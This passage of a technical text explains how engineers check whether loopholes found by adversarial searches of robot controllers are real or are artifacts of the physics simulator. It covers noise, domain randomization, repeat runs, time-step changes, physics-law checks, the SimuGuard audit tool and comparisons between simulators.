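The simulator's actuator limits have to be based on what the hardware can do rather than what its usual controller commands. Many motors can briefly exceed their rated torque. If the simulator caps torque at the rated value, the search cannot find any specification gap that depends on exceeding it.

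Actuator limits also don't restrict the energy that contacts add. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the can flew off after the gripper had released it, so no limit on the motors could have prevented the throw.

### Noise in sensors and motors

Adding noise to the simulator is the oldest of these measures. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. They measured how much the real sensors and motors fluctuated, then ran evolution five times for each task with no noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount. The team judged by eye how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. The match depended on the noise level and was very good at the measured amount. The team warned that the Khepera, which rolls on a flat floor and rarely needs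 to touch anything, is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) divided a simulator into the parts that model something real, which he called the base set, and the arbitrary parts needed to make the simulation complete. He argued that a controller transfers to the real robot if it relies only on the base set and tolerates the inaccuracies there. Adding noise to the arbitrary parts can keep controllers that depend on them from scoring reliably. According to the hypothesis, a simulator built this way can be as crude and incomplete as one likes. Jakobi tested it with simulators based on simple look-up tables, and the resulting controllers ran robustly on two real robots. One performed a small memory task, and the other distinguished a triangle from a square and steered towards the triangle.

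For the can, the base set would include its weight and the friction of the gripper pads. The arbitrary parts would include the number of solver iterations and the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. Writing down this division before a search is useful, but somebody has to know which parts to hide with noise and how much noise to use. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gives no general method for deciding this, and that it is hard to know where to add the noise for legged robots.

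Noise works best against exploits that need precise timing. In the earlier example, where a body sinks into the floor between time steps, a well-timed contact turned an arrival at 2 m/s into a departure at 18 m/s. If noise makes the timing completely random, the body still leaves faster than it arrived in about nine out of ten cases, with an average departure speed of about 9 m/s. The noise halves the reward but leaves a strong incentive to exploit the bounce.

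Whether the sensors share noise also matters. If eight sensors have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.35, so a controller that combines them can still respond to tiny differences that exist only in the simulator. Averaging does not reduce noise that all the sensors share. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports better transfer with a model that adds shared noise to the usual independent noise.

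With noise in the simulation, a single run no longer settles a candidate's score, so the search has to repeat runs or risk selecting candidates that scored well by chance. The search may also miss a real loophole that requires precise control, such as balancing the can on the edge of the gripper, if the simulated noise is greater than the robot's.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization varies the simulator's physics. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), lists the quantities that researchers usually vary, including masses, shapes, friction, contact settings, motor delays and sensor noise. Most methods draw new values at the start of each run and keep them fixed. Changing them at every step can create false motion. For example, if the cubes in a stack change size but not position, they lose contact or overlap.

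Randomization can also introduce artifacts, so the range of values needs care. The review warns that low masses quickly lead to equations that the usual integrators cannot handle. In the floor-contact example, the ratio of stored to arriving energy rises as the mass falls. With a step of 0.001 s, the ratio is a harmless 0.1 for a 1 kg body but 2 for a 0.05 kg body, which means the floor returns twice the energy it received from the lighter body. The review also notes that the time needed to estimate an average over simulators grows exponentially with the number of parameters varied, so it advises starting with a few important parameters.

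In an adversarial search, how scores from different simulators are combined matters as much as which parameters are varied. Suppose the impossible throw works in only one of ten simulators, scoring +18.9 there and −0.9 in the other nine. Its average is +1.08, well above the +0.20 for holding the can in the air. If the search uses the minimum score instead, the throw gets −0.9 and is rejected. EPOpt, a training method that Muratore and colleagues used for comparison in 2019, is less strict than taking the minimum and optimizes performance in the worst part of the simulator family.

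However, this strict rule suits training better than testing. A controller should work over the whole plausible range of friction because nobody knows the exact value, but a loophole is real even if it works only at the friction the real robot has. If the jammed can stays up at a friction coefficient of 0.6 and slips at 0.3, taking the minimum rules out the finding, though the real shelf may well have a coefficient of 0.6. A fairer rule is to keep findings that work over a connected part of the plausible range and review them individually, though this lets some artifacts back in. Scoring candidates in several physics engines also catches errors that one engine makes at every setting, but it takes more computing time.

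### A stopping rule for randomized training

Ordinary domain randomization has no test for whether the sample of simulators is large enough. Muratore, Gienger and Peters designed a procedure called SPOTA to provide one. It trains a candidate policy on a few sampled simulators, five at first. Then it trains 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate but continuing on freshly sampled simulators. It compares each reference with the candidate on those fresh simulators, using the same starting positions and noise for both. If the references do much better, the candidate has adapted too closely to its own sample.

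SPOTA averages these gaps and resamples them 1,000 times to get an upper limit with about 95% confidence. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, it adds simulators and starts another round. The thresholds were 50 for a robot that balances a ball on a plate and 60 for a cart that balances a pole. With rewards of at most 1 per step and the discounting used in the experiments, each threshold is roughly 6% of the highest possible score. The final limits were 46.4 and 55.1, respectively.

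The policies then ran on both machines without further training. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but succeeded in only 2 trials on the real ball balancer and none on the real cart. Each policy had 40 trials on the ball balancer and 10 on the cart. The randomized policies from SPOTA and EPOpt transferred in most cases. Since EPOpt has no such stopping rule, the experiments support randomization more than they support the rule.

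The performance gap was larger on the cart, and Muratore and colleagues suspected wear in a plastic gear, which no simulator in the family modelled. They acknowledge that the estimate assumes the real machine lies within the randomized family, which nobody can guarantee. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because each round requires solving 21 learning problems to produce one policy.

An adversarial search can apply SPOTA's basic idea with less computation by scoring its findings again on simulators it did not use. A finding that appears only in the original sample of simulators is probably an artifact of that sample. SPOTA's threshold is less useful here because it limits how far a policy is from the best one, while a specification tester needs to know whether a particular bad behavior is possible.

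### Real tests as a second objective

Mouret and colleagues used a few real trials of their walking robot to learn where the simulator is reliable, rather than trying to make every gait transfer. Their transferability function predicts, from a description of a simulated run, how much the real run will differ from it. The search then maximizes both the simulated score and the predicted agreement with reality.

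They argue that predicting whether the simulator agrees with reality is easier than predicting the real score, because a model of the score would have to learn the robot's physics from a handful of trials. A model of agreement may only have to learn that fast gaits do not transfer, or that a robot whose body rises above a certain height in simulation is making an unrealistic jump, a common fault in such simulators.

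In the experiment, each simulated gait had three descriptors: distance covered, average body height and final heading. The search ran for 200 generations with 40 gaits each. Every 20 generations, the robot performed the gait that differed most from the others, which gave about ten real trials per search. For gaits the robot had not tried, the method estimated the disagreement as a weighted average over those it had, giving similar gaits the most weight.

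The resulting gaits covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in simulation. They also went significantly further on the robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials and optimizing in simulation followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot. The search found good gaits in the region where simulation and the robot agreed, but it did not find the longest gait in either, which was about 1,500 mm in both.

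The can shows how the choice of descriptors can fail. Suppose the only descriptor is the can's highest point, and the team has made two real tests. A gentle lift to 1.1 m agreed with the simulator to within 0.02 m. The throw to 24.7 m failed completely, with a disagreement of 24.7 m because the real can never left the floor. If each test counts in inverse proportion to its distance, a new throw to 20 m gets a predicted disagreement of

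(0.02/18.9 + 24.7/4.7) / (1/18.9 + 1/4.7) ≈ 19.8 m

and the search drops it without a further real test. Now take a run in which the can sticks to an open gripper, a known simulator error, and rises to 1.15 m. Its highest point is only 0.05 m from that of the gentle lift, so the same formula predicts a disagreement of about 7 cm. The search accepts it, although a real can would stay on the floor. Adding the gripper's opening as a descriptor would separate the two runs, but only after somebody had thought of it.

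Later work applied the approach to other machines. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues) added a learned transferability estimate to the objectives for a DARwIn-OP humanoid. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes similar work on a flapping robot, but notes that the model's accuracy still limits such a search.

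That limit is more serious for an adversarial search, because a behavior that the simulator gets wrong in detail can still point to a real loophole. If the simulator inaccurately models how a jammed can hangs, the second objective steers the search away from all jamming, including cases that would work on the robot. The real trials also need safeguards, because the search is designed to propose unusual and possibly violent motions. Another use of physical trials is to measure bounds on the reality gap.

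### Ruling out badly modelled regions

When engineers know where the simulator is poor, they can subtract a penalty there or end the run, as Taylor and Massey did. Either measure is easy to add to a search, but a penalty has to be large enough. Subtracting 1 from the thrown can's score leaves +17.9. The penalty must exceed 18.7 to make throwing the can score lower than holding it, and a different defect might need a larger one. Ending the run and rejecting it avoids having to choose a penalty.

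The search can also find artifacts that stay below a threshold. Suppose the threshold rejects any run in which a body's speed jumps by more than 1 m/s in one step. With a step of 2 milliseconds, gravity changes a falling can's speed by only about 0.02 m/s per step. A false contact that cancels this change at every step can hold the can in the air indefinitely without exceeding the threshold. The threshold therefore removes the thrown can from the results, but the search may return a hovering can instead.

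Engineers can place these limits well only if they have data from the regions involved. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem in retail, where a store uses a demand simulator to decide how much to order. If the store sells out, its records do not show whether it could have sold more. They prove that, without further assumptions, data from the actions a system takes cannot reveal a change in the outcomes of actions it never takes. If such a change makes an untried action the best one, recalibrating the simulator on ordinary data still leads the system to choose a worse one.

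Their setting differs from robotics, and they are concerned with a world that changes after calibration, but their point about untried actions also applies here. A thousand recordings of the arm lifting cans gently can fit the simulator very well to gentle lifting, but they contain no information about what happens when the gripper grinds a can into the floor, which an adversarial search is likely to try. Parikh and colleagues compare ways of deliberately trying other actions, and favor randomized trials on a limited sample when a bad action is expensive and the world may not have changed. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be a small set of planned rough-handling tests with cheap cans and a protected gripper.

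### Loopholes lost with the artifacts

Suppose an unrestricted search would return 40 genuine gaps and 60 artifacts, and a set of restrictions removes 30% of the gaps and 90% of the artifacts. The engineers now have 34 findings to check, of which 28 are genuine, so the share of useful findings has risen from 40% to 82%. But they have also lost 12 genuine gaps, and they can't see this from the results. These percentages are invented, and measured ones for adversarial searches are hard to find.

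The specification defects lost this way probably involve mostly throwing, jamming, sliding and fast contact, which are difficult to simulate and which people also tend to forget when they write a specification. Narrow controls, strict scoring across simulators and a transferability objective all push the search away from these motions. Realistic actuator limits are the main exception, as long as they match the hardware.

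Engineers can estimate how many specification gaps a restricted search misses by planting some, as Agrawal did in program contracts. They delete a known requirement from the robot's specification, for example that the gripper must be empty at the end, and check whether the search under each restriction still finds a run that ends with the robot holding the can. If a restricted search misses planted gaps that a looser one finds, the restriction is too tight. The planted gaps should include some that only rough contact exposes, because a run that ends with the can held is easy to find under almost any setting.

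Another option is to run the search twice. The first search uses the restrictions and gives the engineers a short list of findings that are mostly worth investigating. The second search drops every restriction except the actuator limits and excludes what the first one found. The engineers check its results within a fixed budget. These results will include more artifacts, so each finding needs stronger evidence before anyone changes the specification.

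## Checking a finding in the simulator that produced it

Engineers can expose many artifacts without a second simulator or a real robot. They can rerun the finding unchanged, rerun it with a shorter time step or a different solver, and check the recorded motion against the laws of physics. These checks require the starting state, the random seed and every motor command, so a search should save these for each run it might return.

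### Repeating the run

Driving simulators often give different results for the same input. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations varied between runs, although the scenario and the driving system stayed the same. They found no such variation in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. In their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they used a newer version of CARLA and different scenarios. They found that 43.6% of CARLA scenarios were flaky, meaning that their outcome changed on repetition, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive.

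The earlier CARLA figure includes scenarios where a car ran two red lights in one run and one in another, so the share that switched between passing and failing may be smaller. But ten runs can miss rare changes. A scenario with a different outcome in 5% of runs has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of giving the same outcome in all ten.

The rate of flaky tests depends heavily on the setup. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied two kinds of flakiness in two simulators and five test setups. The milder kind affected between 4% and 68% of the generated tests, and the more severe kind reached 74% in some setups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% flaky tests. Because the rate varies so much, engineers have to measure it in their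 own simulator.

The variation has several causes. The same operations in the same order always round the same way, but (a + b) + c can round differently from a + (b + c), and the order can change between runs when several processor cores or a graphics card share the work. Some game engines also base the length of each time step on how long the previous frame took to draw. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that repeated CARLA runs deviated from their average path by up to 59 cm. The runs stayed within 1 cm only if the computer's load was at most 75% and the simulation ended at the first collision. The second condition is a problem for testing robot arms, because their tasks require contact with objects.

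A different outcome on a rerun doesn't prove that a finding is an artifact. In one CARLA scenario, the tested car meets a red car at a four-way stop. Sometimes it gets through safely, sometimes it hits the red car, and sometimes neither car can move. All three outcomes could happen on a real road, and small differences in timing determine which one occurs. In one run of the flakiest scenario, however, a software bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier. Both scenarios count as flaky, and the only way to tell them apart is to watch the runs.

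A repeatable simulator also repeats its errors, so a stable outcome does not prove that a finding is real. Repetition measures how reliably the finding occurs in this simulator, which the engineers need to know before they can interpret any later check. If a finding appears in only half of all runs, its absence from one run with a new solver is very weak evidence that the old solver caused it.

### How many repeats are enough

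Suppose the engineers want to distinguish a finding that recurs in 95% of runs from one that recurs in 50%. They could require it to appear in at least 9 of 11 new runs. A 50% finding gets that far by luck with probability

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 3.3%

where 55, 11 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 9, 10 and 11 recurrences. A 95% finding falls short 1.5% of the time. Eleven is the smallest number of runs that keeps both errors below 5%. Keeping both below 1% takes 17 runs and at least 14 recurrences. With only five runs, all of which must succeed, the rule wrongly rejects a 95% finding 23% of the time.

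The run that the search returned doesn't count towards the eleven, because the search selected it for its result. If 1,000 harmless motions each trigger some simulator fault in 1% of runs, a search that tries each motion once will return about ten findings, and 99% of the repeats of those findings will show nothing unusual.

Repeat runs can be slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so eleven runs of one finding would take almost two and a half hours. Stopping at the third miss saves time, because the finding can then no longer reproduce in nine of the eleven runs. Rejecting a finding that reproduces half the time takes about six runs.

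Shortening the run can also help. Delta debugging, a standard method for this, repeatedly removes pieces of a failing input and keeps any shorter version that still fails, until nothing more can be removed. It normally judges each version by a single run, which is unsafe in a flaky simulator. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) instead used repeated runs and a statistical comparison that also checks whether the shorter test still produces the same kind of failure. They tried this on software that assigns elevators to passengers and on a simulated wheeled robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because removing parts of the input also removed much of the incidental randomness.

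Shortening a 30-second run of the robot arm could leave only the half second in which the gripper pinches the can against the floor. The shorter run would be quicker to repeat and would narrow the search for the cause.

### Halving the time step

Behavior that a real robot can produce should not depend on how finely the simulator divides time. Earlier examples of such dependence are the oscillator that gains energy under the explicit Euler method and the 1 kg body that reaches the floor at 2 m/s just after the engine has checked for contact.

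| Time step | Oscillator's energy after one second (start = 1) | Speed at which the body leaves the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2.70 | 18 m/s |
| 5 ms | 1.65 | 3.0 m/s |
| 2.5 ms | 1.28 | 2.1 m/s |
| exact physics | 1.00 | 2.0 m/s |

After two halvings, the false rebound almost disappears, but the oscillator still has 28% too much energy. In both cases, one halving is enough to show that something is wrong, but not to find the right answer.

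If the error shrinks in proportion to the step, as it nearly does for the logarithm of the oscillator's energy, two runs are enough to estimate the error-free value. It is twice the finer result minus the coarser one:

2 × ln 1.65 − ln 2.70 ≈ 0.00

A logarithm of zero means no growth, so all of the energy gain came from the integrator. The same calculation can separate the real part of a finding from the false part. If a creature swims at 2.0 m/s with the original step and 1.2 m/s with half of it, its estimated true speed is 0.4 m/s, so it can swim, but much more slowly than in the search result. The estimate fails when the error isn't proportional to the step, as with the body on the floor, so a third run with a quarter of the step is a sensible check.

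Some artifacts grow when the time step shrinks. The false overlaps that Zhou and colleagues traced typically needed 5.4 m/s to clear in one 4 ms step, and would need 10.8 m/s in one 2 ms step. An engineer who expects errors to shrink with a finer step might take the faster throw as confirmation of the finding. A result that keeps changing with the step, in either direction, counts against the finding. The run that holds the can at 1.10 m should score about +0.20 at every step length.

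Changing the simulation time step must not change the test. If the arm receives a new command every five steps, halving the step makes it receive commands twice as often. The timing of commands and of any simulated delays, noise and filters therefore has to stay fixed in seconds. Contact settings may also depend on the step. MuJoCo, for instance, rejects contact time constants shorter than two steps.

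### Changing the solver

Changing the time step may not help identify errors in collision detection, but these errors often disappear when the engine computes contacts differently. PhysX, the engine in which the can shot off, normally carries contact information over from one step to the next, and it uses a different contact routine when this feature is off. Zhou and colleagues turned the feature off and replayed the motor commands from 37 can-task episodes in which an object had shot off. Only 2 of the replays still contained such an event, and the can's typical peak speed fell from 7.9 to 0.9 m/s.

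In another benchmark, a tube flew out of a rack at 2.6 m/s when PhysX ran on a GPU. When PhysX ran on a CPU from the same saved state, it detected no overlap between the tube and the rack, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. Building the rack from convex blocks instead of a triangle mesh also removed the false contact. Both changes take little work because they stay within one simulator, but agreement between separately written simulators is stronger evidence because they share less code.

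### Innocent divergence

Motion with a lot of contact can change for reasons that have nothing to do with a defect. If a can lands on its rim, a difference too small to see may decide whether it falls left or right. Any change to the time step or solver creates such a difference at the first contact. If differences double every tenth of a second while the arm handles the can, a difference of a billionth of a metre grows to a centimetre in about 2.3 seconds.

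Zhou and colleagues replayed 260 episodes from the five container tasks in a version of PhysX with the false contact repaired. Of the 197 successes in which their detector had found nothing wrong, 27 (14%) failed on replay. The repair also slightly changes ordinary grasping contacts, so every replay drifted from its recording at some point. An engineer who rejected every finding that failed under a new solver would have wrongly thrown out many of these runs.

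One remedy is for the engineers to replay the finding unchanged until a tenth of a second before the suspicious event and make the change only then, so that the earlier grasping and lifting can't drift. This works only when they can locate that event. A finding such as a can jammed against the shelf edge has no single such moment, so they can compare batches of runs instead. They run it 20 times with the starting position shifted by a fraction of a millimetre, then 20 more times with the same shifts and half the time step. If the can stays up in 14 of the first runs and 13 of the second, individual runs may differ but the behavior has survived. If it stays up in 14 and then in none, the finding almost certainly depends on the time step.

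### Testing the trace against physical law

If the search saved the state of every body, the recorded motion can be checked without a new run. An energy budget is the most useful first check. In the worked example, the can that the gripper pinches against the floor takes off at 22 m/s, which is 2.4 J of energy if it weighs 10 grams. If the gripper can press with at most 50 N and the can gives way by 5 mm, the gripper does at most 50 · 0.005 = 0.25 J of work on it. Even if the can sprang back and all of that work became motion, it would leave at about 7 m/s. A real can might therefore squirt out of a gripper, but not at 22 m/s. The budget has to include energy that is stored slowly and released quickly, or real behavior such as a compressed spring letting go will be mistaken for a defect.

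Momentum is more useful for catching quiet errors than throws. In a throw, a false contact can push the can up and the floor down with equal force, so momentum balances even though the simulator has added energy with no physical source. A quiet error might be a can that hangs against one finger of an open gripper and rises with it. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the finger has to press sideways with at least twice the can's weight to hold it up. Nothing presses back from the other side, so a real can would accelerate away from the finger at about 20 m/s². If the can stays against the finger and isn't hooked over anything, the trace violates Newton's second law even though the can's speed and height look normal.

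Overlap between bodies is harder to judge, because soft contacts allow a little of it. Its growth rate is more informative than its depth, since two bodies can't sink into each other faster than they move. In one benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found a bottle and a gripper finger that overlapped by 30 mm after a single step in which the bottle had moved 0.1 mm. In a sample of flagged events from another benchmark, 15 of the 18 with overlap growth that motion couldn't explain were real artifacts, compared with 8 of the 62 with a contact shallower than 3 mm.

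The starting state deserves the same check. Of 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks, 650 placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. The physics engine pushed them out at up to 1.8 m/s, but they came to rest before the robot moved, so its success rate barely changed. An adversarial search that controls the arm's timing might well catch an object in the air.

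### PhyFu and the detection of failures in video

Engineers can also look for broken physics before any search begins. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, built a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program many generated inputs to provoke errors. In a frictionless system that isn't chaotic, two different starting states under the same forces can't lead to exactly the same final state. PhyFu takes a valid starting state, changes it slightly, and uses the physics engine's own gradients to adjust the change and try to make the two final states match. The engine's motion is wrong if the final states match while the starting states still differ, and its gradients are wrong if the final states never match.

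Xiao and colleagues tested four engines (Brax from Google, Warp from NVIDIA, Taichi and Nimble) in eight combinations of engine and scene, with 10,000 inputs for each. In about 20 days they found 5,932 inputs, roughly 7% of the total, that produced wrong results without crashing the engine. Some of these inputs produced errors only in the gradients, which matter only to a search that uses them.

However, PhyFu's rule can't be used to check a grasping run, because friction can bring different starting states to the same end state. For example, a can that slides across the floor at 1 m/s and one that slides at 2 m/s may come to rest in the same place. Xiao and colleagues justify assuming no friction by arguing that engines don't yet handle it well and that users commonly switch it off. But a gripper holds things by friction, so the assumption doesn't suit grasping. PhyFu can therefore show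 that an engine has faults and help its developers fix them, but it can't show whether a particular finding depends on one.

Video is the easiest record for a person to review. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs can review it too. They collected 1,000 clips from video games, half of which showed a physics failure. Gravity violations such as hovering cars made up 40% of the failures, other violations of Newton's laws 28%, and objects passing through each other 13%. The best detector, which asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how natural the motion looked, classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate task, identifying which physical law a clip violated, the best method reached 89.5%.

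The detector caught 62% of the failures and raised a false alarm on about 24% of the normal clips. At those rates, about 80% of its alarms would be correct if 60% of a search's findings were artifacts, but only about 22% would be correct if 10% were artifacts. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better. Even a perfect viewer would miss a jump in speed that happens between two frames, as the ejected can's did.

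### How SimuGuard works

SimuGuard combines most of these checks. Zhou and colleagues released the tool in October 2026 and used it to audit robot benchmarks. It records the motor commands, the contacts and the state of every body at each physics step, then looks for objects that suddenly move without a physical cause. An object becomes a candidate if it touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step. It must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, and either fly freely or keep colliding violently with its container.

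Two filters remove false positives. With the first, SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object is moving more than 1.5 times as fast as it would in free fall. For example, an object that has fallen 0.3 m should be moving at √(2 · 9.81 · 0.3) ≈ 2.4 m/s. On a task that involves dropping bottles into a bin, this filter removed all 20 flagged events. The second filter handles objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor. SimuGuard discards the event if the object moves less than 1.5 times as fast as the thing carrying it.

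SimuGuard replays the episode by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded commands from the first step. The replays match the recordings bit for bit, but only because the tool restores some easily forgotten details. PhysX can't reload a saved state exactly once bodies are touching, so every replay has to start from the beginning. MuJoCo starts each contact calculation from the previous solution. LIBERO's own code alters that starting point, and none of 33 replays on that benchmark was exact until SimuGuard restored it too. One benchmark's success check uses the commanded gripper opening, and without that value only 7 of 12 replays gave the recorded verdict.

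With an exact replay available, SimuGuard can change one setting and attribute any difference to it. In its strictest form, it caps the speed at which the engine may separate the ejected object from whatever it overlaps. The cap of 1 m/s applies to that object alone, from 0.1 seconds before the event to 0.2 seconds after it. The benchmark's own success check then scores the result. For the control model LingBot-VA on five container tasks, the replays gave these results:

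| Recorded outcome | Episodes with an artifact | Outcome reversed with the cap | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Success | 19 | 10 | 9 |

As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the same short cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, starting when the gripper first touched an object. None of the outcomes changed, so the reversals are hard to explain as ordinary divergence.

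By the strict test, the simulator caused 21 of the model's 44 failures on these tasks. The true number is probably higher. Of the 40 failed runs with an artifact, 32 passed with the cap on every body until the end of the episode, and 34 passed with the recorded commands in the repaired engine. These broader changes also affect later contacts, so a run can pass for other reasons. But when the model ran afresh in the repaired engine, it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original, which also suggests that the strict test misses some failures caused by the simulator.

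### SimuGuard's own errors

SimuGuard's reliability depends on the task. On the can task, most of its flags were right. Engineers who didn't know where the clips came from also reviewed 20 clips from this task that were chosen to be confusing, including the fastest ordinary motions, and judged none of them implausible. On RoboLab, a benchmark with 120 varied tasks, SimuGuard flagged 764 of 4,800 episodes, but only about 26% of these flags marked real artifacts. On RoboDojo, the figure was 30%. Many of the false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on the table and from fruit that overlapped its plate at the start of the episode.

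SimuGuard misses fewer artifacts than it raises false alarms. Among 200 unflagged episodes from these two benchmarks, a reviewer found one artifact, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues estimate that SimuGuard catches 84% of the artifacts on RoboLab. A plain speed limit that flagged the same number of episodes would catch 65%, though a speed limit tuned on the reviewed clips did about as well overall as SimuGuard. Someone sorting a search's findings can use the detector to choose which clips to watch first, but the replay provides better evidence.

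### Unwanted behavior that counts as success

Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard to keep a benchmark from scoring correct behavior as failure. An adversarial search has the opposite problem, because its artifacts are unwanted behavior that the specification counts as success. The bottom row of the table is the closest evidence for that case. Of the 19 successes with an artifact, 10 depended on the artifact. For example, an ejected can may land back in the basket, and the benchmark scores this as success.

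Replaying a run with one thing changed also works well for findings, where the engineers would recompute the robustness value after the change. With the separation speed capped at 1 m/s, the thrown can rises about 5 cm and falls back, and the robustness value drops from +18.9 to −0.9. Suppose instead that the arm holds its can at 1.10 m while an unrelated cup jumps off the table. SimuGuard would flag this run too, but capping the cup's speed leaves the robustness value at +0.20, so the gap in the specification remains. Like the nine successes that stayed successes, this run contains an artifact, but its result doesn't depend on it. Discarding every flagged run would lose findings of this kind.

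The detection rates don't apply to adversarial search, because the audited models ran into artifacts by accident, whereas a search can favor artifacts that no threshold catches. A can that hovers on a false contact moves at less than 0.5 m/s, so it never becomes a candidate. A can that sticks to an open gripper moves only as fast as the gripper. Zhou and colleagues needed a separate rule for sticking objects, which they wrote after a person noticed the stuck remote control.

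A search that is penalized for triggering SimuGuard's flags would learn to avoid them, so it is safer to keep at least one check out of the search and apply it only to the findings. This also saves computing time, because recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms to every physics step in one of the simulators, which is a lot over a million runs. The search needs to save only seeds and commands, and the engineers can record everything else when they replay the few runs it returns.

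### The checks applied to the ejected can

The original can, which flew out of its basket in the benchmark, passes the repetition test. Zhou and colleagues replayed its episode exactly through all 60,922 physics steps, and the can took off at the same step every time. The throw would have looked like a dependable result if the team had run only this test.

The physical checks show that the throw is a simulator defect. One step before the throw, the can was drifting at 0.2 m/s, so it could move only 0.8 mm in the next 4 ms, yet the engine reported an overlap of 27.5 mm in that step. The energy check also fails, because nothing touching the can could have supplied 2.4 J. The can's change in momentum would require a stationary basket to exert an average force of about 55 N, more than 500 times the can's weight.

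Changing a solver setting also works here, if the engineers do it late enough in the replay. Replaying the commands in the repaired engine kept the can below 1 m/s, but the arm's motion had already drifted from the recording thousands of steps before the throw, so this alone would prove little. The team got stronger evidence by writing the can's position back into the engine, unchanged, just before the throw. This has no physical effect, but it makes PhysX discard its stored contact information for the can. The artifact disappeared in 6 of the 9 episodes where the team tried it.

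Finally, they gave PhysX's contact code the recorded positions of the two pieces that had supposedly collided, a part of the can and a part of the basket wall. They did this in a small separate program with no robot or motion, so nothing could drift. The pieces were 21 mm apart, but the old version of the code still reported the 27.5 mm overlap. With the smaller threshold from the newer version, it reported no contact.

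## Repeating a finding in a second simulator

A second engine written by other people using other methods is unlikely to contain the same fault as the first. A finding that depends on a fault in one engine should therefore disappear in the other, while behavior that follows from ordinary mechanics should remain.

Zhou and colleagues repeated in MuJoCo their test of the can in its basket. With its default settings, MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of the 300 positions, against 91% for PhysX. MuJoCo's soft contacts push overlapping bodies apart gradually, with a default time constant of 20 ms. When the team shortened this to 8 ms, MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of positions. Engineers who had stiffened MuJoCo's contacts for other reasons would therefore often see the can thrown in MuJoCo too.

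The throws in the stiffened MuJoCo were weaker, typically 2.0 m/s instead of 8.8 m/s. At 2.0 m/s a can rises about 20 cm, so one that started on the floor would not reach 0.9 m and the run would not satisfy the formula. Engineers should recompute the robustness value in the second simulator, because a similar-looking event may not satisfy the specification there.

### How often verdicts repeat

Most of the measurements come from falsifying driving systems. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They searched for dangerous encounters in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, collected 400 scenarios from each, and ran each set in the other simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian in a dangerous encounter.

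Of the 229 unsafe scenarios from PreScan, only 78 (34.1%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In the other direction, 212 of 236 (89.8%) repeated. The scenarios that were safe at first show how much these repeats are worth:

| Direction | Unsafe scenarios that stayed unsafe | Safe scenarios that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | 34% (78 of 229) | 22% (38 of 171) |
| Pro-SiVIC to PreScan | 90% (212 of 236) | 0% (0 of 164) |

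An unsafe verdict in PreScan does little to predict the verdict in Pro-SiVIC, because scenarios that were safe in PreScan were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC almost as often. PreScan is a much better check on findings from Pro-SiVIC than the reverse. The right-hand column is needed because a repeat rate can also be high when nearly every scenario fails in the second simulator.

Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not repeat, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they still came dangerously close, but the system detected the pedestrian. Scores that depended mainly on motion agreed fairly well between the simulators. A score that depended on the sensor model differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. Borg and colleagues recommend relying on more than one simulator and choosing scores that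 depend as little as possible on sensor models.

### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined separate searches in two simulators, a procedure they called digital siblings. They tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using BeamNG, which models a vehicle as masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which uses rigid bodies.

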